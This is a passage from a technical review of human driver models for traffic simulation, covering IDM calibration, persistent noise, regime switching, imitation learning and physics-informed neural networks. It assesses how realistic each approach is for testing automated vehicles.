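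$$\operatorname{Cov}[e(t),e(t')] = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length scale ℓ determines how long an error lasts. If ℓ is 1.5 s, the correlation between errors is 0.95 when they are half a second apart and almost zero when they are five seconds apart. From their fitted length scale, Zhang and Sun concluded that a driver's actions over the past five seconds or so help to predict the next one. Their "memory-augmented" IDM produced more realistic driving than a version with independent errors and represented its uncertainty better.

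Persistence also affects calibration. Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, link it to drivers' tendency to carry on with what they are doing, and warn that ignoring it biases the fitted parameters. Ignoring it also makes the fit look more certain than it is. A 50-second recording at five readings per second contains 250 readings. If the correlation between errors fades with a time constant of one second, those readings give only about as much information about an average as 25 independent ones. Treating all 250 as independent makes the margin of error about three times too small.

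### Drawing each driver from a distribution

Drivers with the same parameters have the same habits, even with persistent noise. Kusari and colleagues gave each background vehicle in SUMO its own IDM parameters, drawn from distributions estimated from the Ann Arbor recordings. They used Bayesian calibration, which produces a probability distribution over parameter values instead of a single best set.

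The calculation starts from a prior distribution p(θ), which expresses what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Here θ stands for the whole set of parameters. Bayes' rule then weights each set by how well it explains the recordings:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior distribution. Suppose the prior for a driver's time gap has a mean of 1.6 s and a standard deviation of 0.4 s. Four independent readings, each with an error of 0.4 s, average 1.2 s. The posterior then has a mean of 1.28 s and a standard deviation of 0.18 s. If 100 such readings had averaged 1.2 s, the mean would be 1.20 s and the standard deviation 0.04 s.

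The IDM's posterior has no such simple solution, so Kusari and colleagues explored it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program starts with a set of parameters and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts the change if the new set is more probable. If the new set is, for example, 0.3 times as probable as the current one, the program accepts it with probability 0.3. Over many steps, it visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability.

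The first test of the method used artificial data from 50 simulated vehicles, all running the IDM with identical parameters. After 100,000 steps, the averages of the estimated distributions were close to the true values. The distributions still had some width, all of it due to uncertainty, since the drivers were identical. Sampling 50 new drivers from these distributions would therefore produce 50 different drivers, unlike the original ones. Fitting a single set of parameters to a large number of varied drivers leads to the opposite error, because the posterior becomes narrow and no longer reflects the differences between them.

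A hierarchical model keeps uncertainty and driver heterogeneity apart. In Zhang and Sun's version, each driver d has a parameter set θ_d that comes from a population distribution:

$$\ln \theta_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\ln \theta,\ \Sigma).$$

The population average is θ, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much drivers differ. The logarithms keep every parameter positive. Estimates for drivers with short recordings move towards the population average, while estimates for drivers with long recordings depend mostly on each driver's own data. A simulator can then draw new drivers from the population distribution. Zhang and Sun combined this distribution with their persistent errors, so the model has both lasting differences between drivers and randomness within each driver. Like the white-noise model, it still assumes that drivers watch the road all the time.

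Kusari and colleagues' fit to the real Ann Arbor data gave an implausible mean minimum gap of 63.9 m for motorways, compared with 7.0 m in an earlier study. A simulated driver with this value would stop about 64 m behind the car in front. A kilometre of stationary queue would hold about 14 cars, each 5 m long, compared with about 83 at a gap of 7 m. If an automated vehicle moved in 25 m ahead of such a driver at the same speed, the equation would produce braking of more than 6 m/s². The fit probably went wrong because they had discarded stop-and-start driving and fitted accelerations moment by moment instead of whole trajectories.

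### Combinations that no driver has

Even good estimates can produce unrealistic drivers if the simulator draws each parameter separately. Data from steady following at 20 m/s mainly determine the desired gap, g₀ + vT. If that gap is 22 m, a minimum gap (g₀) of 2 m with a time gap (T) of 1 s fits, but so does 12 m with 0.5 s. The posterior would include both pairs but give almost no probability to 2 m with 0.5 s or 12 m with 1 s, which separate draws could produce.

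If the simulator draws g₀ and T independently from those values, half of the drivers get a desired gap of 22 m. A quarter get 2 m with 0.5 s, and so follow at 12 m, while the last quarter get 12 m with 1 s and follow at 32 m. Nobody in the data drove in either of these ways. The general formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_0+vT) = \operatorname{Var}(g_0) + v^2\operatorname{Var}(T) + 2v\operatorname{Cov}(g_0,T).$$

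In this example, the covariance is negative and exactly cancels the other two terms. Without it, the desired gap has a standard deviation of 7 m. An automated vehicle tested in traffic simulated without the covariance might have near misses with tailgaters who exist only because of the sampling method.

Kusari and colleagues drew each parameter's value from a histogram, choosing a bar with probability proportional to its height and then a random value within that bar. Each histogram covers only one parameter, so this method loses the correlations between parameters. They could have kept the correlations by drawing whole steps from the Metropolis–Hastings run, since each step is a complete set of parameters. Zhang and Sun's covariance matrix also keeps them, because its off-diagonal entries describe how the parameters vary together.

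### Switching between driving regimes

A simulated driver with fixed parameters can't be relaxed at one moment and impatient a minute later. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, therefore let the driver switch between several regimes during a drive, each with its own set of IDM parameters. At every step the driver stays in the current regime or moves to another, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current regime. The analyst can't observe the regimes and has to infer them from the acceleration, which makes this a hidden Markov model.

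With five steps per second and a 98% chance of staying in the same regime at each step, a driver would remain in a regime for 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 s on average. Changes in behaviour therefore persist, although the chance of leaving a regime does not depend on how long the driver has been in it. A second hidden variable represents the traffic situation, such as dense traffic or approaching a slower car, to separate the driver's behaviour from the surrounding conditions. The two variables change jointly.

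Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 100 pairs of vehicles from HighD in which one had followed the other for more than 50 s. The last column of the table shows the result of applying their parameters when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m.

| Regime | v₀ (m/s) | g₀ (m) | T (s) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | Remaining error (m/s²) | Acceleration in the example (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
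| Single regime for all driving | 38.6 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.33 | 0.40 | +0.06 |
| Cautious following | 31.5 | 4.3 | 1.60 | 0.13 | 1.42 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Aggressive following | 34.1 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 0.33 | +0.77 |
| Congested cruising | 11.3 | 10.2 | 3.09 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 0.23 | −0.50 |
| Steady following | 33.1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.51 | 0.08 | +0.16 |
| High-speed seeking | 42.1 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 0.11 | +0.43 |

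A model with a single parameter set averages these responses, so it hardly accelerates. With five regimes, the model can respond to the same situation with anything from moderate slowing to brisk acceleration, and each regime has a smaller error than the single set.

However, the parameters are not ready for use in a simulator. With a maximum acceleration of 0.14 m/s², a car would need more than a minute to reach 10 m/s from rest. The recordings also come mostly from congestion, with an average speed of 5.7 m/s (about 21 km/h), so even the "high-speed seeking" regime provides little information about free-flowing motorway traffic. Requiring 50 s of following probably favoured slow cars, because they stay longest on the fixed stretch of road that a drone films.

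The close match to recorded accelerations is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues used the whole recording to decide which regime a driver was in at a given moment, including what the driver did afterwards, information that isn't available during a simulation. They didn't run the model in closed loop, and they acknowledge that it treats the remaining errors as independent in time, an assumption Zhang and Sun had already shown to be wrong.

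Regime switching captures variation within a driver more richly than noise does, because the driver's whole response changes. Zhang and colleagues also rate the model as excellent at handling differences between drivers, which is hard to accept. All drivers share the same five regimes and switching probabilities, so the model cannot represent one driver's lasting habits. In one of their four example drives, the driver spent nearly all the time in the two most assertive regimes, while the other three drivers moved among the calmer ones. That looks like a lasting difference between people, though a minute of driving is too short to be sure.

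### Do people follow automated vehicles differently?

All of these models assume that drivers respond to how the car ahead moves, not to what kind of car it is. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, tested this assumption with 47 drivers in a fixed-base simulator in Delft. Each person drove four scenarios, in which the other vehicles looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. Vehicles driving in the automated style obeyed the speed limit and kept constant time headways.

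After driving through motorway on-ramps and junctions, the participants followed the last of four cars in a line on a single-lane road for an average of 5.7 minutes. The first car in the line followed a preset speed profile with stretches at 30, 50 and 70 km/h and one hard stop. Only the lead car's appearance differed between scenarios in this final part, so any effect of driving style had to come from what participants had learned to expect earlier in the drive.

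Reddy and colleagues fitted the IDM separately to each of 173 drives, after excluding those with very long headways. They also fitted a variant called IDM+, which uses whichever of the speed and gap terms is more restrictive instead of subtracting both. The typical error in spacing was about a quarter of the average spacing of 56.5 m. They then used regression to relate the fitted parameters to the scenario, the driver's characteristics and the order of the drives.

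Reddy and colleagues set a lower limit of 0.5 m/s² on maximum acceleration, so their search could not have found the values of 0.07 to 0.37 m/s² in three of the HighD regimes. They published their limits, but Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* that researchers rarely document such choices, even though they affect the results of supposedly automatic calibration. Hickert and colleagues built an open benchmark, which includes the memory-augmented IDM, to make these choices visible in other studies.

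In the Delft regressions, drivers' minimum gap behind a car that looked automated was smaller by 1.3 m in the IDM and 1.6 m in IDM+. Their desired speed was also 6 km/h lower in the IDM, but the 1.6 km/h reduction in IDM+ was not statistically significant. The paper's summary also reports shorter time gaps, but the evidence for this is weak. The median time gap was 0.45 s shorter when the car both looked and drove like an automated one, but neither appearance nor driving style had a significant effect on the time gap in either regression.

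Age and practice had larger effects than the automated appearance. Drivers aged 70 or over kept a minimum gap about 4 m longer and a time gap about 1 s longer than the youngest group, and their desired speed was about 10 km/h lower. These parameters vary together across the population, which is another reason not to draw them separately. In their second and fourth drives, people kept a minimum gap at least 2 m smaller than in their first. Each regression table has 70 coefficients besides the intercepts, so we would expect three or four to be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

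The experiment therefore gives only modest support for changing a driver model when the leader is automated. It also took place in a simulator, where drivers risked no real crash, and it tested just one version of automated driving. Reddy and colleagues found two earlier traffic simulations that made such a change, both assuming that people keep further away from automated vehicles. One used time gaps of 2.4 s behind automated vehicles and 1.8 s behind human drivers. In a field test they also cite, people who trusted automation followed a recognisable automated vehicle more closely, while sceptics kept further back. If that is right, a single adjustment for all drivers would hide a real difference between them.

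Each person in the Delft data drove several times, so the data can also be used to estimate how much drivers differ from one another. For both the minimum gap and the time gap, nearly half of the variation the regression did not explain was between drivers. The rest was between drives by the same person, which includes fitting errors as well as real changes in behaviour. On these figures, a simulation that includes only one kind of variation would miss a large part of the total.

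## Neural networks trained to imitate human drivers

The IDM and its variants use equations whose form researchers chose in advance. A neural network replaces such an equation with a very flexible function containing thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights so that the function's output matches what recorded drivers did. The modeller does not have to decide beforehand whether drivers have a desired speed or a preferred gap.

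### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to train such a network is behavioural cloning. The analyst splits the recordings into pairs, each with a situation and the acceleration the driver chose in it. For car-following, the situation can be just the follower's speed, the gap and the closing speed. An hour of driving recorded ten times per second gives 36,000 pairs.

The network takes situation sᵢ as its input and returns a predicted acceleration f(sᵢ). The program compares this with the recorded acceleration aᵢ and averages the squared differences over all N pairs:

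$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(s_i)-a_i\bigr)^2.$$

If the driver braked at 1.5 m/s² and the network predicts braking at 1.1 m/s², the squared error for that pair is 0.16. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, L, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually until the error on recordings held back from training stops falling.

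Treiber and Kesting fitted the IDM moment by moment in the same way and came to distrust the method because recorded accelerations are so noisy. With enough data, this noise affects a network less because random measurement errors average out, but so do the differences between drivers.

### Why squared error erases variety

Suppose that in some situation half the drivers accelerate at 1 m/s² and the other half brake at 1 m/s². If the network predicts x, its expected loss is

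$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 = x^2+1,$$

which is smallest at x = 0. The best prediction is to hold a steady speed, which nobody did. In general, squared error is smallest at the mean of the recorded accelerations. It makes no difference whether the two halves are two kinds of driver or the same people on different days, so both driver heterogeneity and within-driver randomness disappear.

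Models that predict the mean response reproduce rare reactions worst. If 99 drivers in 100 hold their speed in a given situation and one brakes at 6 m/s², their mean acceleration is −0.06 m/s². A simulated driver who always follows the mean will never brake hard in that situation.

One partial remedy is for the network to output the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, from which the simulator draws the acceleration. In the first example the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 1 m/s², so steady driving would still be most likely. A mixture of several bell curves could represent both groups properly. But if the simulator draws again every tenth of a second, the same driver may switch between accelerating and braking several times a second.

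### How small errors grow

A network trained by behavioural cloning learns only from situations that human drivers encountered. Once it controls a car, its own errors affect its later inputs. If it drifts a little too close to the leader, it may reach a gap that is rare in the recordings. Its predictions are less accurate there, so it may drift even closer.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting error bound grows with the square of the length of the run. A simple version of the argument goes like this. Let ε be the probability that the network makes a mistake at any one step while it is still in familiar situations, and assume the worst, that it never recovers. A mistake at the first of T steps spoils all T of them, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

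$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With ε = 0.001 and ten steps per second, the limit is about 5 steps for a 10-second run and 20 for a 20-second run. If the network recovered immediately from every mistake, the limits would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Errors in car-following alone are usually less severe than in this worst case, because a network that has learned to slow down at short gaps corrects some of its own errors. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that cloning has worked for car-following on motorways, where recordings cover most of what can happen. They add that when the network also has to steer, its predictions stay accurate for only a few seconds.

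Errors that build up as a model acts on its own output are still a problem. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested two versions of a model that plans a vehicle's path through intersections. At one site, the version trained in open loop collided in about 1.3% of six-second runs when it planned once at the start, but in about 10% when it replanned every half second, each time from the situation its earlier plans had produced. The version trained in closed loop collided in about 4.6% of runs when it replanned at the same interval.

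Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over repeated rounds of interaction. In later methods of this kind, the expert says what to do in the situations the network gets into. That is hard to arrange when the experts are unknown drivers filmed on a Californian freeway.

### Training against a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) doesn't need to question the drivers. It trains two networks against each other. One drives, and the other, a classifier, receives pairs of situations and actions and estimates the probability D that a pair came from a human. The classifier's weights change to make it better at telling the two apart, and the driving network's weights change to make that harder:

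$$\min_{\text{driver}}\ \max_{D}\ \Bigl\langle \ln D \Bigr\rangle_{\text{human}} + \Bigl\langle \ln (1-D)\Bigr\rangle_{\text{network}}.$$

The angle brackets again denote averages. At each step, the driving network receives a reward of −ln(1 − D), which is 0.11 for an action that the classifier rates as 10% likely to be human, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%. The program then adjusts the driving network by reinforcement learning to increase the total reward over the whole run.

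This addresses both weaknesses of cloning. The driving network trains in its own simulated runs, so it gets a score even in awkward situations that no human recording contains. And if real drivers either accelerate or brake, the classifier can easily detect a network that always holds its speed.

Kuefler and colleagues applied the method to NGSIM traffic recordings, 45 minutes each from US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Their network controlled acceleration and steering. It had 51 inputs, most of them from 20 simulated laser beams that measured the distance to surrounding vehicles and how fast it was changing. The other cars replayed their recorded trajectories but switched to IDM braking if they were about to hit the network's car from behind.

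The researchers used both GAIL and behavioural cloning to train networks with and without a memory of earlier steps. The other baselines were a fixed Gaussian distribution, an older cloning method that used a mixture of Gaussians, and the IDM combined with the MOBIL lane-changing rule. Each model drove each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times.

The cloned network without memory was the most accurate for about two seconds, but then its errors built up. Over the full ten seconds, the GAIL networks had fewer collisions than the cloned ones and spent less time off the road. They were the only learned models that could stay on the road for long stretches. GAIL with memory came closest to the recorded drivers on collisions, time off the road and lane changes. It did not match their hard braking, and Kuefler and colleagues attribute this to the network rarely taking extreme actions. It also alternated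 between slight left and right turns on straight roads.

GAIL's collision rate was about the same as that of the IDM with MOBIL, which is suspicious because the IDM should hardly ever crash. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that the replayed cars caused many of these collisions because they could not fully react. The comparison also used a time gap of only 0.5 s and a minimum gap of 1 m for the IDM, neither of which was fitted to the recordings, so it provides little evidence of how GAIL compares with a well-calibrated equation.

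### Filling the road with learned drivers

A safety test needs many simulated drivers. When a network trained among replayed human cars is surrounded by copies of itself, it encounters situations it was not trained on, and its errors start to compound again. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, therefore trained one shared network to drive many cars at once, adding ten cars every 200 rounds of training until there were 100.

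They then ran 10,000 simulations of 20 seconds each with 100 network-driven cars. The shared network stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than one trained on a single car, and it had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. As the number of network-driven cars increased, the single-car network's performance deteriorated much faster than the shared network's.

Because there were still too many accidents, the same group added explicit penalties. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), a car lost 2,000 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 m/s². A smoother version penalised braking from 2 m/s². They trained on the first 15 minutes of the Highway 101 recordings and tested on the remaining 30. The penalties reduced all three events and also brought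 time gaps and the number of lane changes closer to the human figures, although neither was part of the penalty.

These penalties clearly improve simulations of ordinary traffic, but they are a drawback for safety testing because they discourage hard braking, which a tester wants to see at its natural frequency. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show mathematically that training with such penalties can't reproduce penalised behaviour that appears in the recordings. They argue that recorded drivers seldom behave this way, which is reasonable for driving off the road but less so for braking at more than 3 m/s². Their analysis also shows that a single shared network converges to an average over the recorded drivers, and they list the lack of different driving types as a limitation.

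*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated oval track full of IDM cars with four driving styles: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. An ordinary GAIL network that took over one of these cars kept to its style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average driver. A variant called Burn-InfoGAIL inferred the style from the car's recent driving and kept to it, and it had the lowest error over 30 seconds. This was an easier task than recovering human styles from recordings, because real drivers don't fall into four fixed styles.

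*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) compared GAIL with equation-based models in five-second simulations of groups of 20 cars. GAIL had an average cumulative count of 53 collisions on scenes from NGSIM and 15 on scenes from the less crowded HighD motorways, while every version of the IDM had none. The count adds up all vehicles over the whole run, so one pile-up may be counted many times. After five seconds on NGSIM, GAIL's position error was 10.4 m, against 27.8 m for an IDM with textbook settings and 5.9 m for one that the researchers had fitted to the individual drivers. Cars that just kept their initial speed were off by only 6.2 m on NGSIM and had the smallest error of any model on HighD, so a small error over five seconds is weak evidence of realistic driving.

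### Predicting a range of accelerations

Quantile regression tackles the averaging problem more directly, by changing the loss. Instead of one acceleration, the network predicts several quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the acceleration that 90% of the recorded responses in that situation fall below. For a quantile p with prediction q and recorded acceleration a, the pinball loss is

$$L_p = \begin{cases} p\,(a-q) & \text{if } a \ge q\\ (1-p)\,(q-a) & \text{if } a < q.\end{cases}$$

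With p = 0.9, a prediction that is 1 m/s² too low adds 0.9 to the loss and one that is 1 m/s² too high adds 0.1, which pushes the prediction upwards. If F is the share of recorded accelerations below the prediction q, raising q slightly increases the loss at rate 1 − p for that share and reduces it at rate p for the rest. The prediction settles where the two effects balance, at (1 − p)F = p(1 − F), which gives F = p.

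In the earlier example, where half the drivers accelerate at 1 m/s² and half brake at 1 m/s², every quantile below 0.5 settles at −1 m/s² and every quantile above 0.5 at +1 m/s². The network learns both responses without the modeller having to specify the shape of the distribution.

In *A Learning-based Stochastic Driving Model for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) used this loss to train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Its inputs were the speeds of both cars, the distance between them and its rate of change over the past second. It predicted 19 quantiles of acceleration, from 0.05 to 0.95. A smoothing step turned these into a continuous distribution, and the simulator drew an acceleration from it.

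The recordings came from Safety Pilot, a project in Ann Arbor that equipped 2,842 vehicles. Liu and colleagues took 86 cars with suitable cameras and kept only motorway driving above 20 m/s behind another vehicle, about 390 hours. The error fell quickly only up to about two hours of training data, so they trained a separate network for each of the 66 drivers who had at least that much. In 60 cases, the driver's own network had a lower loss than a single network trained on everyone. This suggests lasting differences between drivers. However, the comparison appears to use the single network's overall loss rather than its loss on each driver. If so, the result also reflects how predictable each driver was.

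To simulate traffic, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned these networks to cars on a three-mile single-lane road, with between 500 and 2,000 vehicles entering per hour. Each car kept its network, so drivers differed from one another and each driver's behaviour also varied randomly. The baseline was an IDM with white noise, calibrated to the same recordings. They used cross-entropy to measure how closely the simulated distributions matched the recorded ones, with lower values indicating a closer match.

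| Distribution | Quantile network | IDM with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| Distance to leader | 0.448 | 0.924 |
| Time headway | 0.448 | 0.762 |

The network does better than the IDM on all three measures, with the largest margins on distance and time headway, where the IDM does badly. Even a perfect match would not normally give a cross-entropy of zero, so the table doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

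The comparison also favours the network for a reason unrelated to its loss function. The IDM vehicles all had the same parameters, with a maximum acceleration of only 0.15 m/s², while the networks represented dozens of different people. Liu and colleagues did not try giving each IDM vehicle its own fitted parameters, which might have closed much of the gap in time headways.

The model's extremes need more caution. Its lowest quantile is 0.05, and at ten steps per second a driver's acceleration should fall below that quantile 1,800 times an hour, far more often than drivers brake in an emergency. The smoothing step, rather than the data, therefore determines how hard these simulated drivers brake in the most extreme cases. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their simulated traffic can produce realistic crashes and near-crashes.

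Each draw is also independent of the last, apart from what the network can infer from the past second of driving. *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this weakness by making the random part of the acceleration persist over time, as in Zhang and Sun's version of the IDM. Unlike their version, it also lets the size and persistence of the randomness vary with the driving situation.

### Accuracy, collisions and transfer to other roads

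Published accuracy scores for recurrent networks can overstate how well the networks predict driving. *NOVA* (2026) points out that smoothing makes successive readings in a trajectory very similar, and finds a correlation of 0.934 between one reading and the next in its own data. A rule based only on the previous reading would account for about 87% of the variance without any information about the vehicle ahead. The paper's remedy includes testing on vehicles absent from the training data. Kuefler and colleagues had a related problem when they gave their networks the previous action as an input. The networks relied on it too heavily and drove worse.

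A tougher test is to train a model on one road and simulate another. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) did this with the two NGSIM roads and HighD in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*. Every model had the same three inputs: speed, spacing and relative speed. The errors below are weighted averages over all three datasets.

| Training data | IDM: spacing error (m) | IDM: collisions | Plain network: spacing error (m) | Plain network: collisions |
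|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, Interstate 80 | 6.2 | 0 | 7.7 | 149 |
| NGSIM, Highway 101 | 13.6 | 0 | 8.1 | 127 |
| HighD | 11.9 | 0 | 11.4 | 249 |

The plain network had a smaller error than the IDM in two of the three cases, so the IDM doesn't always transfer better. The choice of training road greatly affected both models, which makes it risky to calibrate a driver model on one convenient dataset. Part of the loss of accuracy may come from the different recording rates, 10 readings per second in NGSIM and 25 in HighD. The IDM was far better at avoiding collisions, and even networks partly guided by it had between 76 and 162.

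The network with the lowest error in the study, 5.6 m, had no collisions and was trained without any recorded trajectories. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 car-following situations, asked the large language model DeepSeek V2.5 five times what acceleration it would choose in each, and trained a small network on the majority answers. They also penalised the network if a larger gap led to less acceleration, or if disturbances grew along a line of cars.

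That last constraint suits a controller for automated vehicles better than a model of human drivers. Real queues often amplify disturbances, as the cars in Hefei did, so simulated traffic made up of these drivers would suppress the stop-and-go waves that an automated vehicle must handle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and accepted a slightly larger spacing error to get the extra stability.

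More recent safety results are similar. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) calibrated several driver models for simulated motorway traffic. The IDM crashed in 0.06% of cases and Gipps's model in none. Three kinds of neural network crashed and left the road much more often. One of these networks predicts a mixture of normal distributions, so representing the variety of human responses is evidently not enough to prevent these failures.

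### Opaque weights and missing near-crashes

Liu and colleagues' small network has more than 5,000 weights for each driver, and a tester cannot make the driver more aggressive by changing one of them, as they can by shortening T in the IDM. The tester could instead pick the network of an aggressive driver, if the recordings include one. It is also much harder to find out why the simulated car does something odd than it is with the IDM.

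Machine learning can also produce readable models. In *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent propose and revise explicit equations, guided by classical models and the errors of earlier attempts. On three outside datasets, with parameters fitted separately to each trajectory, the resulting equation had a spacing error 8% to 22% lower than the best of eleven other equations. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with neural networks, so their results can't show whether a readable equation is less accurate than a neural network, or by how much.

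A model can learn only from what the recordings contain, and they contain very few near-crashes. The 390 hours from Safety Pilot were recorded at speeds above 20 m/s, so they cover at least 28,000 km, a tiny fraction of the distance Americans drive for each road death. Training data limited to speeds above 20 m/s also contain no examples of the car in front coming to a stop.

Even when a recording includes an emergency, ordinary training gives it almost no weight. Suppose those 390 hours contained ten seconds of near-crash driving, or 100 readings out of 14 million, and a cloned network got the acceleration wrong by 5 m/s² in every one of them. Its mean squared error would rise by 25 × 100 / 14,000,000, or less than 0.0002. Typical errors in everyday following are hundreds of times larger, so training does little to correct the mistake. Analysts can give rare events more weight, but with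 only a handful of emergencies, the network may simply memorise them.

GAIL probably has a similar problem. If the human recordings include almost no emergency braking, the classifier can label all emergency braking as artificial and rarely be wrong. This may be one reason Kuefler and colleagues' network seldom braked hard.

Collisions caused by learned drivers are poor substitutes for human ones. A person typically hits the car in front after looking away or misjudging its speed, whereas a cloned network hits it after drifting into a situation its training data doesn't cover. This can happen even when the network receives updates on the car in front ten times a second. An automated vehicle rear-ended by such a driver has not failed a meaningful test. Scaling the number of collisions down to the human rate doesn't fix this, because they happen in different situations from human collisions.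 CARL, a hybrid model from 2024, uses a cloned network at short gaps, which is risky because these mistakes matter most there.

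## Physics-informed networks and weighted pools of equations

A neural network can drive badly in situations missing from its training data. A car-following equation gives usable results in almost any situation but is less flexible in fitting everyday driving. Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. A physics-informed network learns from recorded driving, but its training penalises departures from an equation. A weighted pool contains only equations, and the simulator more often uses those that fit recorded driving better.

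### A penalty for departing from the equation

Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, trained networks to predict a follower's acceleration from its speed, spacing and closing speed. The "physics" they added comes from car-following models such as the IDM, which are guesses about human behaviour rather than laws of nature.

Training uses two sets of situations. The N recorded situations sᵢ come with the accelerations aᵢ that drivers chose. Another M situations, called collocation states, have no recorded response, so the equation supplies an acceleration e(sⱼ) for each. The network f then minimises

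$$L = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(s_i)-a_i\bigr)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(f(s_j)-e(s_j)\bigr)^2.$$

The weight α sets the balance. At α = 1 this is ordinary behavioural cloning, and at α = 0 the network just copies the equation. Suppose that one situation appears equally often in both sets, that drivers' mean acceleration in it is m, and that the equation gives e. The loss is then smallest at

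$$x = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)e.$$

If α is 0.7 and drivers brake at 0.2 m/s² on average where the equation gives 1 m/s², the network learns to brake at 0.44 m/s².

Mo and colleagues either calibrated the equation before training the network or adjusted its parameters during training. When they are adjusted during training, the parameters appear only in the second term, so the equation is fitted to the network while the network learns from the drivers. Adjusting them during training usually gave smaller errors than calibrating first.

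The car-following equation is used only during training, because the simulator runs only the network. *Knowledge-data fusion dominated vehicle platoon dynamics modeling and analysis* (2025) criticises this secondary role and proposes building the equation into the model itself. The penalty for departing from the equation also can't guarantee safe driving, because it discourages departures without preventing them.

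### How much the equation helps

Mo and colleagues first used artificial drivers who followed the IDM with some added noise, so the equation in the penalty was correct. They trained on between 20 and 1,000 readings. Averaged over these sizes, the penalty reduced the squared error by 16.8% in emergency braking but by only 1.3% in cruising, where the right answer is always zero. "Emergency" overstates the braking, however, because they capped it at 2 m/s², about a quarter of what a car can manage on a dry road.

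They then used the NGSIM recordings, pairing each situation with the acceleration one second later to allow for reaction time. On both Highway 101 and Interstate 80, the physics-informed networks had lower errors than either the plain network or the IDM alone. Their advantage over the plain network shrank as the amount of data grew.

The training sets in these experiments had only 5 to 100 readings, and a camera takes 100 readings of a single car in ten seconds. The network had about 330,000 weights, so the plain version could hardly have done well with so little data. By comparison, Liu and colleagues used only drivers with at least two hours of recordings, or about 72,000 readings per driver. The small-data experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether the penalty still helps with datasets of the usual size.

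The choice of α also favours the hybrid. Mo and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and chose the weight with the lowest error on the test data. Since α = 1 is the plain network, a hybrid chosen this way can hardly do worse than that network. They did repeat the comparison with 50 random training samples, and the hybrid's median error was again lower. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says the method substantially outperforms both plain networks and plain equations, which is a generous reading of these results.

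Training such a network can also be unreliable. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling*, retrained Mo and colleagues' network from the published code with the weight fixed at α = 0.9. Its position error was 8.1 m, with a standard deviation of 4.0 m. Their best method drops the fixed weight and changes the direction of any training step that would reduce the combined loss but increase one of its two parts. This cut the error to 5.7 m and the standard deviation to 0.2 m. They did not report results for a plain network or the IDM alone in this test, so the improvement can be credited to the training method, but the equation's contribution remains unknown.

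A second paper from the same group, *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025), reports less encouraging results. It counts a hybrid as a failure unless it beats both of its components by more than 1%. On detector data from Utah, the two hybrids tested ranged from 0.2% less accurate than a plain network to 1.2% more accurate. Neither gained more than 1% on both traffic density and speed, so both counted as failures. These models predict the density and speed of whole traffic streams, so the result doesn't carry over directly to car-following, but it does show that adding an established traffic equation doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

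### When the equation is wrong

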